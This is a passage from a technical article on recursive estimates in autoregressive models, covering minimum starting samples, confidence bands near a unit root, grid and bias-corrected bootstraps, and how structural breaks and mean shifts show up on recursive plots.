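    x = x - x.mean(axis=1, keepdims=True)
    est = (x * z).sum(axis=1) / (x**2).sum(axis=1)
    print(n, est.mean(), est.std())
```

### A rule for the starting sample

The two formulas lead to a simple rule. The analyst decides on the largest tolerable standard error, s, and the largest tolerable bias, b, and starts the plot when both conditions hold:

n ≥ (1−φ²)/s² and n ≥ (1+3φ)/b

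With s = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a series with φ = 0.5 needs 75 observations for the standard error and 50 for the bias, so the plot should start at 75. With φ = 0.9, it needs 19 for the standard error and 74 for the bias, so the plot should start at 74. The starting point lies between about 60 and 100 for any φ from 0 to 0.95, which helps because φ is unknown. The analyst can use the full-sample estimate of φ in the formulas, provided they also try somewhat higher and lower values.

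The tolerances should depend on what the forecasts are for. With φ = 0.9, 35% of today's deviation remains after ten steps, but a downward bias of 0.05 in the estimate lowers the forecast share to 20%. Someone forecasting that far ahead might want to halve b, which doubles the required sample to 148 observations. Someone forecasting only the next observation could accept more bias. A model with a trend needs (2+4φ)/b observations, or 112 with φ = 0.9 and b = 0.05.

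Models with extra lags and seasonal terms need more data. A minimal increase keeps the residual degrees of freedom the same as in the AR(1). An AR(1) fitted to 75 observations has 74 rows and two coefficients, which leaves 72 degrees of freedom. A quarterly AR(4) with a constant and three seasonal dummies has eight coefficients, so it needs 80 rows, or 84 observations, to match that.

This allowance is often too small for individual lag coefficients, because neighbouring lags carry much of the same information. If the true process is an AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and the analyst fits an AR(2), the standard error of the first lag coefficient rises from √(0.19/n) to √(1/n), so it takes more than five times as many observations to reach the same precision. The sum of the two coefficients has a standard error of √(0.20/n), almost as small as that of the single coefficient in an AR(1). A plot of the sum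 can therefore begin much earlier than plots of the separate coefficients.

Seasonal terms also increase the number of observations needed. Hyndman notes in the blog post *Fitting models to short time series* that seasonality usually uses up m−1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of periods in a year. For monthly data, that is 11. Each month's effect is estimated from one observation a year, so 75 monthly observations provide only six or seven for each month. Hyndman suggests reducing the number of coefficients with Fourier terms, which describe the seasonal pattern with a few smooth waves.

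### What the published rules rest on

Many published minimums are based only on the number of parameters. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, work out the minimum for three common types of seasonal model. *Know your time series* cites their figures for seasonal exponential smoothing as nine quarterly or 17 monthly observations, the length of the season plus five. Hyndman and Kostenko stress that reaching the minimum does not ensure adequate estimates, that noisier data require longer samples, and that published tables oversimplify the problem.

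The software company SAS uses a similar count in its *Data Requirements* for a forecasting procedure. Its stepwise autoregressive method needs at least as many observations as there are lags and trend terms combined, so a model with 13 lags and two trend terms needs 15. Least squares would need 28 to fit the same model exactly, because it needs 15 rows of data and the first row uses 13 earlier values. SAS warns that results might be poor without much more data than the minimum.

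Fixed counts are less well supported. SAS's *ARIMA Procedure*, which covers autoregressions and other models, recommends at least 30 observations because estimates from fewer might be poor. A textbook section, *Forecasting very short time series*, says there is no justification for the "magic number of 30", since the requirement depends on the number of parameters and the randomness of the data. The formulas support this objection. At 30 observations, an AR(1) with φ = 0.5 has a standard error of 0.16 and a bias of −0.08, while one with φ = 0.9 has a standard error of 0.08 and a bias of −0.12, so the main source of error changes from noise to bias as φ rises.

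Box and Jenkins, whose book popularised these models, recommended at least 50 observations. According to Krone and colleagues, this was to keep the bias of the Yule–Walker estimate within reasonable limits. At 50 observations, the bias is −0.06 for φ = 0.5 and −0.09 for φ = 0.9. Whether those values are reasonable depends on the forecast horizon.

Researchers comparing forecasting methods often reserve a fixed share of the data for the first estimate. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, say this share is usually about two thirds or more and call the choice an ad hoc rule of thumb. They recommend forecasting from the earliest possible date and giving the early errors less weight. One of their schemes divides each squared forecast error by 1 + xₜ′Pₜ₋₁xₜ, the same factor that standardises the recursive residuals. In their simulations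 with small samples, this approach selected the correct model considerably more often than the standard approach. Their derivation assumes regressors that do not depend on past errors, so the weights are approximate for an autoregression.

### Trimming in break tests

Another common fraction, 15%, comes from tests for a structural break at an unknown date. Such a test splits the sample at each candidate date, compares the coefficients before and after, and takes the largest standardised difference. It customarily excludes the first and last 15% of dates. Hidalgo and Seo, in *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample*, trace this recommendation to a 1993 article by Donald Andrews, which also showed that the usual statistics grow without limit if the test includes every date. Splits near the ends compare a handful of observations with all the rest, and the largest of these noisy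 comparisons keeps growing with the sample. Trimming gives the statistic a stable distribution from which to calculate critical values.

This purpose has little to do with how precise a single estimate needs to be. Fifteen percent of a 60-observation sample is nine observations, far too few to estimate an AR(1), while 15% of 1,000 is 150, which may be more than necessary. If the chosen tolerances require 75 observations, the two rules give the same starting size only when the sample has 500.

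Trimming also weakens the test against breaks near the ends. Hidalgo and Seo prove that conventional trimmed tests cannot reliably detect a break of fixed size within roughly the first or last √n observations (about 14 at each end for a series of 200), however long the series is. In their simulations of an ordinary regression with late breaks, trimming 15% gave much lower power than trimming 5%, and the choice could reverse the conclusion from the same data. They propose a test without trimming, which rescales the statistic to stop it from growing. With large-sample critical values, this test rejected constancy too often, even in moderately large samples. Critical values from a bootstrap (repeated simulation from the fitted model) largely solved the problem.

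### The cost of starting late

Starting a recursive plot late can also hide an early break. Suppose the mean of a series rises from 2 to 4 after observation 40, and the analyst plots recursive estimates of the mean up to observation 200. If the plot begins at observation 30, the estimates stay near 2 for ten observations and then turn upward, so the date of the break is visible. If it begins at observation 75, the first estimate is about 2.93, because it already combines 40 observations from before the break with 35 from after it. The estimates then drift up to 3.6, and the plot never shows the old mean of 2.

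However, starting at observation 75 removes most of the artificial drift in an estimate of φ, although no starting point can both avoid this drift and cover the earliest dates. With φ constant at 0.9, the average estimate rises by only 0.03 between observations 75 and 200, compared with 0.17 between 20 and 200.

A sensible compromise is to calculate the estimates from an early date but mark the point where they meet the chosen tolerances, for example with a vertical line. The analyst should set that point before looking at the plot, since it is easy to find a start that makes the path look stable or unstable. A sharp movement before the line is weak evidence of a break, but it is a reason to run the recursion backward or look for older data.

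Some series are too short for the rule. With 60 annual observations and tolerances of 0.10 and 0.05, the series ends before the plot can start when φ is 0.5 or 0.9. Relaxing the tolerances to 0.15 and 0.10 allows a start at observation 34 or 37, but noise and bias could then easily cause movements of 0.1 or more in the early estimates.

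## Drawing the confidence bands, and when the normal approximation fails

Most software draws the band 1.96 standard errors on either side of the recursive estimate. This band works well for a long series with moderate persistence and a steady error variance. In other cases it can miss the true coefficient much more often than 5% of the time, usually because the whole band lies too low.

### Where the usual band comes from

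In an AR(1), let xₜ₋₁ be the previous value minus its sample average. The estimation error is then

φ̂ − φ = Σxₜ₋₁εₜ / Σxₜ₋₁²

Suppose φ is between −1 and 1 and the sample is long. Each product in the numerator has a mean of about zero, and the sum of the n products is approximately normal by a central limit theorem. The denominator behaves like a fixed number, so the ratio is approximately normal too, with the variance (1−φ²)/n from the previous section. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, which gives the band.

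This argument assumes that the coefficients are constant, that the model has enough lags, that φ is strictly between −1 and 1, and that the errors have a finite variance that does not depend on the past. It also needs n to be large enough that the numerator is approximately normal and the denominator is nearly constant. Even then, the 95% level applies to each date separately, so the band is not a test of the whole path.

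### Short samples and high persistence

The band contains φ when the t-statistic, (φ̂ − φ)/standard error, lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Under the normal approximation, this statistic averages zero. In an autoregression with positive φ, it averages less than zero because the estimate is biased downward. Repeating the earlier bias calculation for the t-statistic gives

average t ≈ −(1+2φ)/√(n(1−φ²))

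The numerator has 2φ where the bias formula has 3φ because the t-statistic divides by the square root of Σxₜ₋₁², which halves the effect of the random denominator.

With φ = 0.5 and 100 observations, the statistic averages −0.23, which matters little. With φ = 0.9, it averages −0.64. If the statistic is normal with that mean and a variance of 1, the band lies entirely below φ in about 9% of samples and entirely above it in 0.5%, instead of 2.5% each. The dependence between numerator and denominator that causes part of the bias also gives the estimates a long tail of low values.

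A linear trend increases both the bias and this shift, which becomes −(2+3φ)/√(n(1−φ²)). Hansen (1999), in *The Grid Bootstrap and the Autoregressive Model*, simulated 5,000 samples for each combination of φ and n to measure how much the shift distorts the normal band's coverage in this case. The band had a nominal coverage of 90%, so it should lie entirely below φ in 5% of samples.

| True φ | Band too low, 60 observations | 120 observations | 240 observations |
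|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 23% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 76% | 77% | 77% |

The band lay entirely above φ in at most 2% of samples. For φ = 0.9 and 120 observations, the shift formula predicts that the band will lie entirely below φ in 25% of samples, close to the simulated 23%. The shift therefore accounts for most of the failure when φ is below 1.

This also explains why replacing 1.96 with a value from Student's t distribution hardly helps. Student's t allows for the estimation of σ² by widening the band equally on both sides. With 30 observations, an AR(1) has 27 degrees of freedom, and the critical value rises only from 1.96 to 2.05. When φ = 0.9, the average t-statistic is about −1.17, and the share of bands that lie entirely below the true φ falls from roughly 21% to 19%. Reducing that share to 2.5% would require a critical value of about 3.1 on that side.

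Nankervis and Savin (1988), in *The Student's t Approximation in a Stationary First Order Autoregressive Model*, reached the same diagnosis by simulation. The main problem was the location of the t-statistic's distribution, not its shape. Once they adjusted the statistic to have the right mean and standard deviation, Student's t was accurate. The adjustment is easy to calculate for a plain AR(1), but with another predictor it depends on further unknown parameters.

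### At and near a unit root

When φ = 1, the normal approximation fails at any sample size. The series is then a running total of past errors, so a few long excursions dominate Σxₜ₋₁². This sum remains random relative to its average size no matter how many observations there are, and it depends on the same errors as the numerator. The t-statistic therefore follows a different distribution, named after David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, who tabulated it.

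When the model includes an intercept, the middle 95% of the large-sample Dickey–Fuller distribution runs from about −3.12 to 0.23, and the usual 95% band covers φ only about 70% of the time. With a trend, the range is −3.66 to −0.66, so the estimate is almost always below 1. This is why the last row of the table does not improve as the sample grows.

The transition between the two distributions is gradual. Close to a unit root, the distribution of the t-statistic depends mainly on n(1−φ), so the normal band can perform badly even in a long sample if φ is close enough to 1. The product n(1−φ) is 3 for φ = 0.9 with 30 observations, φ = 0.97 with 100 and φ = 0.99 with 300, and the band performs about equally badly in all three cases.

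On a recursive plot, the band therefore becomes more reliable from left to right. With φ constant at 0.9, n(1−φ) rises from 2 at observation 20 to 20 at observation 200, and the average t-statistic moves from about −1.4 to −0.45. The early bands are wider than the later ones but much less likely to contain the true coefficient.

### Error variance that changes over time

The usual standard error multiplies Σxₜ₋₁² by a single estimate of σ². It is too small if large errors tend to arrive when the series is already far from its mean. This happens when volatility comes in clusters, as in an ARCH model, where a large error raises the variance of the next one. Suppose that variance is a constant plus a times the previous squared error, and the shocks are otherwise normal. In a long sample, the true variance of φ̂ exceeds the usual one by the factor

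1 + 2a(1−φ²)/((1−3a²)(1−aφ²))

With a = 0.3, the factor is 1.77 for φ = 0.3, so the nominal 95% band covers about 86%. For φ = 0.9, the factor is 1.21 and the band covers about 93%. The effect is smaller in a persistent series because xₜ₋₁ then combines many old errors, so the latest one matters less. When a exceeds about 0.58, the errors have an infinite fourth moment and the formula no longer applies.

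Intervals designed for persistent series can fail here too. Mikusheva (2007) tested three such methods, including the grid bootstrap described below, on 120 observations with a trend in *Supplement to "Uniform Inference in Autoregressive Models"*. All three had 95% coverage when the errors were normal with constant variance. With a = 0.3, coverage fell to 88–90% at φ = 0.3 but remained 95% at a unit root. With a = 0.85, it was 70–73% at φ = 0.3 and 91–93% at a unit root.

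A lasting change in volatility causes a similar problem. If the error variance σₜ² changes over time, the factor becomes the average of σₜ⁴ divided by the square of the average σₜ². When volatility rises, the band is least reliable soon afterwards. For example, if the standard deviation of the errors doubles after observation 80, the factor peaks at 1.56 at observation 100, when the new regime makes up a fifth of the sample. Coverage is about 88% at that point and recovers to about 91% by observation 160.

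For a series well away from a unit root, the remedy is a heteroskedasticity-robust standard error:

√(Σxₜ₋₁²eₜ²) / Σxₜ₋₁²

Here eₜ is the residual at date t. The formula weights each date by its own squared residual instead of using a common variance. In long samples, this removes the variance problem but not the downward bias.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Occasional very large errors do less harm than one might expect if the errors are independent and have finite variance. A large εₜ adds one large term to the numerator, but it also pushes the series far from its mean, so the next few observations show clearly how fast the series returns. The large-sample variance, (1−φ²)/n, depends on neither the variance of the errors nor the shape of their distribution.

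Mikusheva's simulations support this for the three specialised methods. With strongly skewed errors, drawn from chi-squared distributions with 4 or 8 degrees of freedom, the methods' coverage stayed between 95% and 97%. But if the errors have infinite variance, the central limit theorem that justifies the normal band no longer applies.

A recording error distorts the estimate more than a large shock does, because the error does not carry forward into later values of the series. Take 100 observations with φ = 0.9 and σ = 1, so that Σxₜ₋₁² is about 526. A mistake of 10 units in one value adds about 100 to the denominator and almost nothing, on average, to the numerator, so the estimate falls from 0.9 to about 0.76. Changing the critical value does not correct this, so the analyst should check isolated spikes in the data before drawing any band.

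### An estimate of 0.93 from 30 observations

Suppose a recursive plot shows an estimate of 0.93 at observation 30. The standard error is √((1−0.93²)/30) = 0.067, so the normal band, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from 0.80 to 1.06. Using Student's t gives an only slightly wider band, from 0.79 to 1.07.

The upper part of this band lies above 1, but the normal approximation requires φ to be below 1. Cutting the band off at 1 would still leave its lower end wrong. To test for a unit root, the analyst should compare the t-statistic for φ = 1, which is (0.93 − 1)/0.067 = −1.04, with the Dickey–Fuller distribution. The statistic falls within the middle 95% of that distribution, which runs from about −3.3 to 0.3 at this sample size, so the data are consistent with a unit root.

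This does not establish that the series has a unit root. The estimate is also consistent with a coefficient of 0.90, for which the t-statistic is only 0.45. Thirty observations are too few to tell whether the series returns to its mean slowly or not at all.

The data provide some evidence against lower values of φ. The t-statistic for φ = 0.80 is 1.94, just inside the normal limits. But if φ were 0.80, the statistic would average about −0.79, so 1.94 is 2.7 standard deviations above its expected value. Allowing for the statistic's nonzero mean at each candidate value of φ raises the lower limit from 0.80 to roughly 0.86. A forecast ten steps ahead would then retain at least 22% of today's deviation from the mean, compared with at least 11% under the normal band.

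### Correcting the bias by bootstrap

In Lutz Kilian's bias-corrected bootstrap, published in 1998, the analyst first generates many artificial series from the estimated coefficients and resampled residuals. The average difference between the estimates from these series and the original estimate measures the bias. The analyst subtracts this bias from the original estimate and generates a second set of series from the corrected coefficients. After correcting the estimate from each new series for bias, the analyst uses the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the corrected estimates as the limits of the 95% band.

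This method extends easily to an AR(p) and takes little computing time. It assumes that the errors are independent and identically distributed, because resampling scatters the residuals randomly over time. Its weakness is that all the simulations start from one corrected estimate. In the example, the estimated bias is about −0.13, so the corrected coefficient would be 1.06. Kilian's procedure shrinks the correction to keep the simulated series stationary, so the interval depends partly on that adjustment.

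Hansen compared this method with several others in the simulations described above. The table gives the share of samples in which each nominal 90% interval contained φ.

| Method | φ = 0.6, 60 obs. | φ = 0.9, 60 obs. | φ = 1, 60 obs. | φ = 0.6, 240 obs. | φ = 0.9, 240 obs. | φ = 1, 240 obs. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal band | 85% | 66% | 24% | 90% | 83% | 23% |
| Bootstrap of the t-statistic | 87% | 82% | 67% | 90% | 87% | 67% |
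| Bias-corrected bootstrap | 88% | 87% | 67% | 91% | 90% | 73% |
| Grid bootstrap | 90% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The bias-corrected bootstrap is much better than the normal band, and nearly as good as the grid bootstrap when φ is 0.9 or less. At a unit root, its interval still misses the true value more than a quarter of the time. Hansen points out that most of these methods were meant for stationary series, so their failure at a unit root is expected, but a forecaster who is unsure whether φ is 0.9 or 1 still needs an interval that works for both.

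### Median-unbiased estimates and the grid bootstrap

The distribution of φ̂ depends on φ, so a better method simulates that distribution for each candidate value and keeps the values compatible with the observed estimate. Andrews (1993), in *Exactly Median-Unbiased Estimation of First Order Autoregressive/Unit Root Models*, did this for an AR(1) with normal errors, finding the median and the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the least-squares estimate's distribution for each φ up to and including 1. The median-unbiased estimate is the φ whose median equals the observed estimate, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The 95% interval contains every φ for which the observed estimate falls between the 2.5% and 97.5% points.

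With 30 observations from a series with a unit root, the median least-squares estimate is only about 0.85. An observed estimate of 0.93 is above that median, so the median-unbiased estimate is 1, the largest value the method allows. The corrected path on a recursive plot may therefore stay at exactly 1 for many dates, but this doesn't rule out a true coefficient of 0.95.

Andrews's interval is exact for an AR(1) with independent normal errors. Andrews and Chen (1994), in *Approximately Median-Unbiased Estimation of Autoregressive Models*, extended the approach to an AR(p) with a trend, where it is only approximate. In 14 long US economic series, their method estimated a unit root in eight and found most of the series substantially more persistent than least squares did.

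Hansen's grid bootstrap uses the t-statistic and draws errors from the residuals, so it doesn't require a normal distribution. For a 95% interval, the procedure is:

1. Choose a grid of candidate values, for example 50 values within six standard errors of the estimate.
2. At each candidate φ₀, generate several hundred series with φ = φ₀ and errors drawn at random from the residuals. In an AR(p), first re-estimate the other coefficients with φ₀ imposed.
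3. Fit the model to each artificial series, compute its t-statistic for φ₀, and find the 2.5% and 97.5% points.
4. Compute the t-statistic for φ₀ from the real data, and keep φ₀ if it lies between those points.
5. Report the lowest and highest values kept, after smoothing the simulated points across the grid if they are uneven.

A conventional bootstrap of the t-statistic carries out step 3 only at the estimate and uses the resulting two points for every candidate value. In Hansen's analysis of US output per head from 1909 to 1988, it gave an upper limit of 0.937 for the persistence coefficient, while the grid bootstrap gave 0.983. The conventional limit was lower because it did not account for the growing downward bias at higher candidate values.

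The following Python code applies the method to the example. It uses normal errors instead of resampled residuals because the example has no underlying data.

```python
import numpy as np

def t_stats(phi, n, reps, rng):
    y = np.zeros((reps, n))
    if abs(phi) < 1:
        y[:, 0] = rng.normal(size=reps) / np.sqrt(1 - phi**2)
    for t in range(1, n):
        y[:, t] = phi * y[:, t-1] + rng.normal(size=reps)
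    x, z = y[:, :-1], y[:, 1:]
    x = x - x.mean(axis=1, keepdims=True)
    z = z - z.mean(axis=1, keepdims=True)
    sxx = (x**2).sum(axis=1)
    b = (x * z).sum(axis=1) / sxx
    s2 = ((z - b[:, None] * x)**2).sum(axis=1) / (n - 3)
    return (b - phi) / np.sqrt(s2 / sxx)

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
est, se, n = 0.93, 0.067, 30
kept = []
for phi in np.arange(70, 116) / 100:
    low, high = np.quantile(t_stats(phi, n, 20000, rng), [0.025, 0.975])
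    if low <= (est - phi) / se <= high:
        kept.append(phi)
print(min(kept), max(kept))
```

Grid intervals are often lopsided around the estimate. For the velocity of money (the rate at which money changes hands) in the United States from 1869 to 1988, Hansen estimated φ at 0.962, with a 90% normal interval of 0.924 to 1.001 and a grid interval of 0.956 to 1.034. On a plot, the least-squares line would run just above the lower edge of such a grid band, because least squares usually underestimates φ.

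### Which methods remain valid up to the unit root

For any fixed φ below 1, the normal band's coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. But the sample size this requires increases without limit as φ approaches 1, so at every sample size coverage is poor for some values of φ. Mikusheva's *Uniform Inference in Autoregressive Models* (2007) therefore applies a stricter standard, uniform validity, which requires the worst coverage over all values of φ to approach the stated level.

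Mikusheva gives an extreme example of the difference between coverage at a fixed φ and coverage at values that approach 1 as n grows. An analyst computes the Dickey–Fuller t-statistic, draws the normal band if the statistic is below −ln n, and otherwise reports the single value 1. At any fixed φ, including 1, this procedure eventually has at least 95% coverage. But at values such as 1 − 5/n, it almost always reports 1 in large samples, so its coverage falls to zero. Analysts who test for a unit root and then treat the answer as certain do something similar.

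The proof shows that the Andrews and Hansen intervals based on the t-statistic are uniformly valid. It also covers a modified version of James Stock's 1991 method, which uses the large-sample distribution for values of φ close to 1. The modification is essential because, in Hansen's simulations, the original method's intervals never contained the true value when φ was 0.6 and the sample had 240 observations. The results extend to an AR(p) with at most one root near the unit circle, meaning that the series has at most one source of very slow adjustment.

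Subsampling, which estimates the distribution of the t-statistic from short blocks of the series, fails when a coefficient is far enough from 1 for the normal approximation to work in the whole sample but too close to 1 for it to work in a short block. The blocks then give the wrong distribution. Mikusheva cites coverage of 77% for φ = 0.6 at a nominal level of 95%, which is lower than the coverage of the normal band.

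Uniform validity is a large-sample property, and the proofs assume that the conditional error variance is constant. *Second Order Expansion of the T-Statistic in AR(1) Models* (2016) proves that the grid bootstrap is more accurate near a unit root than Andrews's method or the modified Stock method, which are also valid. This advantage may be small in practice, as no method was clearly best in Mikusheva's simulations with 120 observations.

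### Exact sets

Dufour and Kiviet (1998), in *Exact Inference Methods for First-Order Autoregressive Distributed Lag Models*, developed confidence sets that do not rely on a large sample. Their models can include other predictors as well as the previous value. Kiviet and Dufour (1997) describe the construction for models with any number of lags. For an AR(1) with a constant, it works as follows:

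1. Choose a candidate value φ₀.
2. Add an extra column, φ₀ᵗ⁻¹, to the regression of yₜ on a constant and yₜ₋₁. If φ₀ = 1, use a linear trend instead. This column removes the influence of the unknown constant and starting value on the test.
3. Compute the F-statistic for the hypothesis that φ = φ₀.
4. Simulate 99 values of this statistic with errors from the assumed distribution, and reject φ₀ at the 5% level if the actual statistic is among the five largest of the 100.
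5. Repeat for other candidates, and keep those that the test does not reject.

If φ₀ is the true value, the actual and simulated statistics come from the same distribution, so each has the same chance of being among the five largest. The test is therefore exact for any number of observations, and even 19 simulations are enough for a 5% test. More simulations increase its power.

The method requires strong assumptions. The analyst must know the shape of the error distribution, though not its variance, and the starting value and other predictors must be independent of the errors. The extra column also uses up information, which matters in a sample of 30. With several lags, Kiviet and Dufour test all the lag coefficients jointly and derive limits for each one from the joint set. These limits are conservative, so they are wider than necessary and cover the true value more often than stated.

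In *Markovian processes, two-sided autoregressions and finite-sample inference for stationary and nonstationary autoregressive processes*, Dufour and Torrès (2000) regress every second observation on the sum of its two neighbours. The coefficient on the sum is φ/(1+φ²). Given those neighbours, the observations being explained are independent of each other, so if the errors are normal, standard regression theory holds exactly and ordinary F tables apply.

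This transformation makes values of φ near 1 hard to distinguish, since it gives 0.488 when φ = 0.8, 0.499 when φ = 0.93 and 0.500 when φ = 1. In their example, US investment in buildings and other structures from 1952 to 1969, the least squares estimate of φ was 0.921, and the two halves of the data gave p-values of 0.81 and 0.57 for a unit root. In one half, the coefficient on the sum was 0.492 with a standard error of 0.021. A 95% interval from that half alone would include values of φ as low as about 0.62.

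### Adding an extra lag

Another approach is to fit one more lag than the model needs. If the series is an AR(1), the analyst regresses yₜ on yₜ₋₁ and yₜ₋₂ but draws a band only for the coefficient on yₜ₋₁. Once the regression controls for yₜ₋₂, the variation left in yₜ₋₁ is approximately εₜ₋₁, which does not accumulate over time. The estimated coefficient therefore has a normal large-sample distribution even at a unit root. With robust standard errors, the approach can also allow for a changing error variance. Econometricians use the same method for impulse responses, which trace the effect of a shock over time.

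Any extra lag makes the estimate less precise. With 30 observations, the standard error in the example rises from 0.067 to about 0.18, and the band extends 0.36 on either side of the estimate. Small-sample bias also remains.

The same reasoning applies to separate lag coefficients in an AR(p). Suppose an analyst writes an AR(2) as

yₜ = c + ρyₜ₋₁ + αΔyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where Δyₜ₋₁ is the latest past change, ρ is the sum of the two lag coefficients and α is minus the second one. Near a unit root, the estimate of ρ has the Dickey–Fuller problem, but the estimate of α is normal in large samples. In Hansen's simulations, a conventional bootstrap of the t-statistic worked well for α except in the shortest samples with a unit root. A plot of the sum, which measures persistence, therefore needs more care than a plot of the second lag coefficient. For impulse responses, which combine several coefficients,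 Mikusheva (2012), in *One-Dimensional Inference in Autoregressive Models With the Potential Presence of a Unit Root*, suggests an adapted grid bootstrap.

### Which band to draw

The normal band is good enough when the average t-statistic is no lower than −0.3. By the shift formula, a nominal 95% band then contains the true parameter value about 94% of the time. The table shows how many observations this requires.

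| φ | With a constant | With a constant and trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 180 |
| 0.8 | 210 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 460 | 1,290 |
| 0.95 | 960 | 2,680 |

Analysts should look up a value of φ somewhat higher than the estimate in this table, since the estimate is probably too low. When the sample is longer than the required length, the normal band is adequate, with robust standard errors if volatility changes. If φ is 0.5, the normal band can be used from the start of a plot that begins at observation 75, but if φ is 0.9, most quarterly economic series are too short for it.

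Below the required length, the grid bootstrap is the best default when the error variance looks constant. Andrews's interval is a good alternative for an AR(1) with roughly normal errors, and its simulated limits can be reused for any series of the same length. The exact sets suit a very short sample if the analyst can justify a particular error distribution. If the series is both persistent and subject to changes in volatility, none of these methods is fully reliable. The extra-lag band with robust standard errors is then safer, although it will often be too wide to be very informative.

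Drawing a grid band at every date is practical. A plot from observation 75 to 200 has 126 dates, and testing 50 candidates at each date with 399 simulations per candidate requires about 2.5 million small regressions. Calculating the band at every fifth date and joining the limits reduces this to about half a million. The plot should keep the least-squares line and show the band's upper and lower limits separately, since the line will rarely be midway between them.

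## Reading the plot: what drifts, jumps and flat lines can mean

Recursive estimates drift even when the true coefficients never change, often in long, smooth runs that look like trends. The estimate at observation 110 uses all the data behind the estimate at observation 100, so most of the error in the earlier estimate carries over into the later one. The analyst needs to know how much movement to expect if the coefficients are constant before looking for a break.

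### How far the estimates wander when nothing changes

Take a stationary AR(1) whose series has variance V. In a long sample of n observations, the estimation error is about Σxₜ₋₁εₜ/(nV), where xₜ₋₁ is the previous value's deviation from the mean. The products xₜ₋₁εₜ are uncorrelated with each other, and each has variance Vσ². An earlier estimate from m observations shares m of these products with the later one, so the covariance between the two estimates is

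mVσ² / (mV × nV) = σ²/(nV)

This is also the variance of the later estimate. The variance of the difference is therefore

Var(early) + Var(late) − 2Var(late) = Var(early) − Var(late)

With φ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.122 at observation 50 and 0.061 at observation 200. The standard error of the difference between the two estimates is √(0.122² − 0.061²), or about 0.106. If the analyst chose these two dates in advance, a rise or fall of up to 0.21 would be unremarkable. Small-sample bias adds an average rise of about 0.04 between the two dates.

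For fixed regressors, Dufour's formulas give the same result exactly. The changes in the estimate from one date to the next are independent, and the variance of each change equals the fall in the estimate's variance at that step. The variance of the change between any two dates therefore equals the total fall in the estimate's variance between them.

Checking whether two pointwise bands overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation, because they can overlap even when the change is too large to be explained by sampling error. In the example, the 95% bands at observations 50 and 200 stop overlapping only when the estimates differ by 0.36, which is 3.4 standard errors of the difference.

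The correlation between the estimates at observations m and n is approximately √(m/n), which is 0.95 between observations 100 and 110 and still 0.71 between 100 and 200. The estimates therefore often stay on one side of the true value φ for long stretches. By a standard result for random walks, the probability that they do so from observation m to observation n is (2/π) arcsin √(m/n), ignoring bias. This happens from observation 100 to 200 in half of all samples, and from 50 to 200 in a third of them.

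The difference between the highest and lowest points on the plot will exceed the 0.21 limit much more often than 5% of the time. Judging the largest movement requires a test designed for the whole path, which the next section covers.

### A sudden break looks like a slow drift

Suppose an AR(1) has a known mean of zero, and its coefficient changes during the sample. Write φₜ for the coefficient at date t. Substituting yₜ = φₜyₜ₋₁ + εₜ into the least-squares formula gives

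φ̂ = Σφₜyₜ₋₁² / Σyₜ₋₁² + Σyₜ₋₁εₜ / Σyₜ₋₁²

The last term is noise that fades as the sample grows. The other term is an average of the old and new coefficients, weighted by the squared previous values, so more volatile periods get more weight.

Suppose φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after observation 100, with σ = 1. The variance of the series is 1/(1 − 0.5²) = 1.33 before the break and, after a few observations of adjustment, 1/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.78. At observation 150, the old regime contributes 100 × 1.33 = 133 to the denominator and the new one contributes 50 × 2.78 = 139. The new coefficient therefore has a weight of 139/272 = 51%, and the estimate tends to 0.5 + 0.51 × 0.3 = 0.65. The table gives the same calculation for later dates and for a fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

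| Observation | Weight on new regime, rise | Estimate, rise | Weight on new regime, fall | Estimate, fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0.50 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 150 | 51% | 0.65 | 19% | 0.74 |
| 200 | 68% | 0.70 | 32% | 0.70 |
| 400 | 86% | 0.76 | 59% | 0.62 |

The parameter jumps between two observations, but the plot shows the estimate still drifting towards the new value 300 observations later. Even the start of the drift is hard to see, because just after the jump the estimate climbs by at most about 0.005 per observation on average, while noise moves it by about 0.01.

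A fall in persistence takes much longer to show than a rise. The estimate moves halfway to the new coefficient after about 48 observations when φ rises and about 208 when it falls, because the large squared values from the persistent period still make up most of the denominator.

This slow response comes from averaging the two regimes, not from a lack of information about the break. Pang, Zhang and Chong (2013), in *Asymptotic inferences for an AR(1) model with a change point*, fit separate coefficients before and after each candidate date and choose the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. They study cases where one of the two coefficients is very close to 1. In large samples, a fall from such a value is easier to date than a rise to it, and the probability of choosing exactly the right date approaches 1. A series with a coefficient near 1 has usually moved far from zero by the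 time of the break, so its sudden return is easy to see. These large values slow the recursive estimate's response to a fall, but they also make the fall easier to date.

### A mean shift looks like higher persistence

If the mean of a series shifts and the model has a single constant, φ̂ rises even though φ has not changed. Most values before an upward shift lie below the full-sample average, and most values after it lie above. Neighbouring values therefore tend to be on the same side of the average, as they would be in a persistent series.

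Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, derive the size of this effect. If a fraction r of the sample comes before a shift of size δ, the shift adds r(1−r)δ² to the sample variance and the same amount to the autocovariance at every fixed lag. The AR(1) estimate is the autocovariance at lag one divided by the variance, so it tends to

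(φV + r(1−r)δ²) / (V + r(1−r)δ²)

With φ = 0.3, V = 1 and a shift of 2 halfway through the sample, the added amount is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. The estimate tends to (0.3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.65. A shift of 4 would give 0.86.

After the shift, the estimate also rises to a peak and then declines. If the shift comes after observation 100, the formula gives 0.47 at observation 110, 0.63 at 150 and a peak of 0.65 at 200, when the two regimes are equally long. The estimate then falls to 0.60 at observation 400 and 0.49 at 1,000 as the old regime becomes a smaller part of the sample. In a model with a known mean, a single break in φ produces no such peak because the estimate keeps moving towards the new value.

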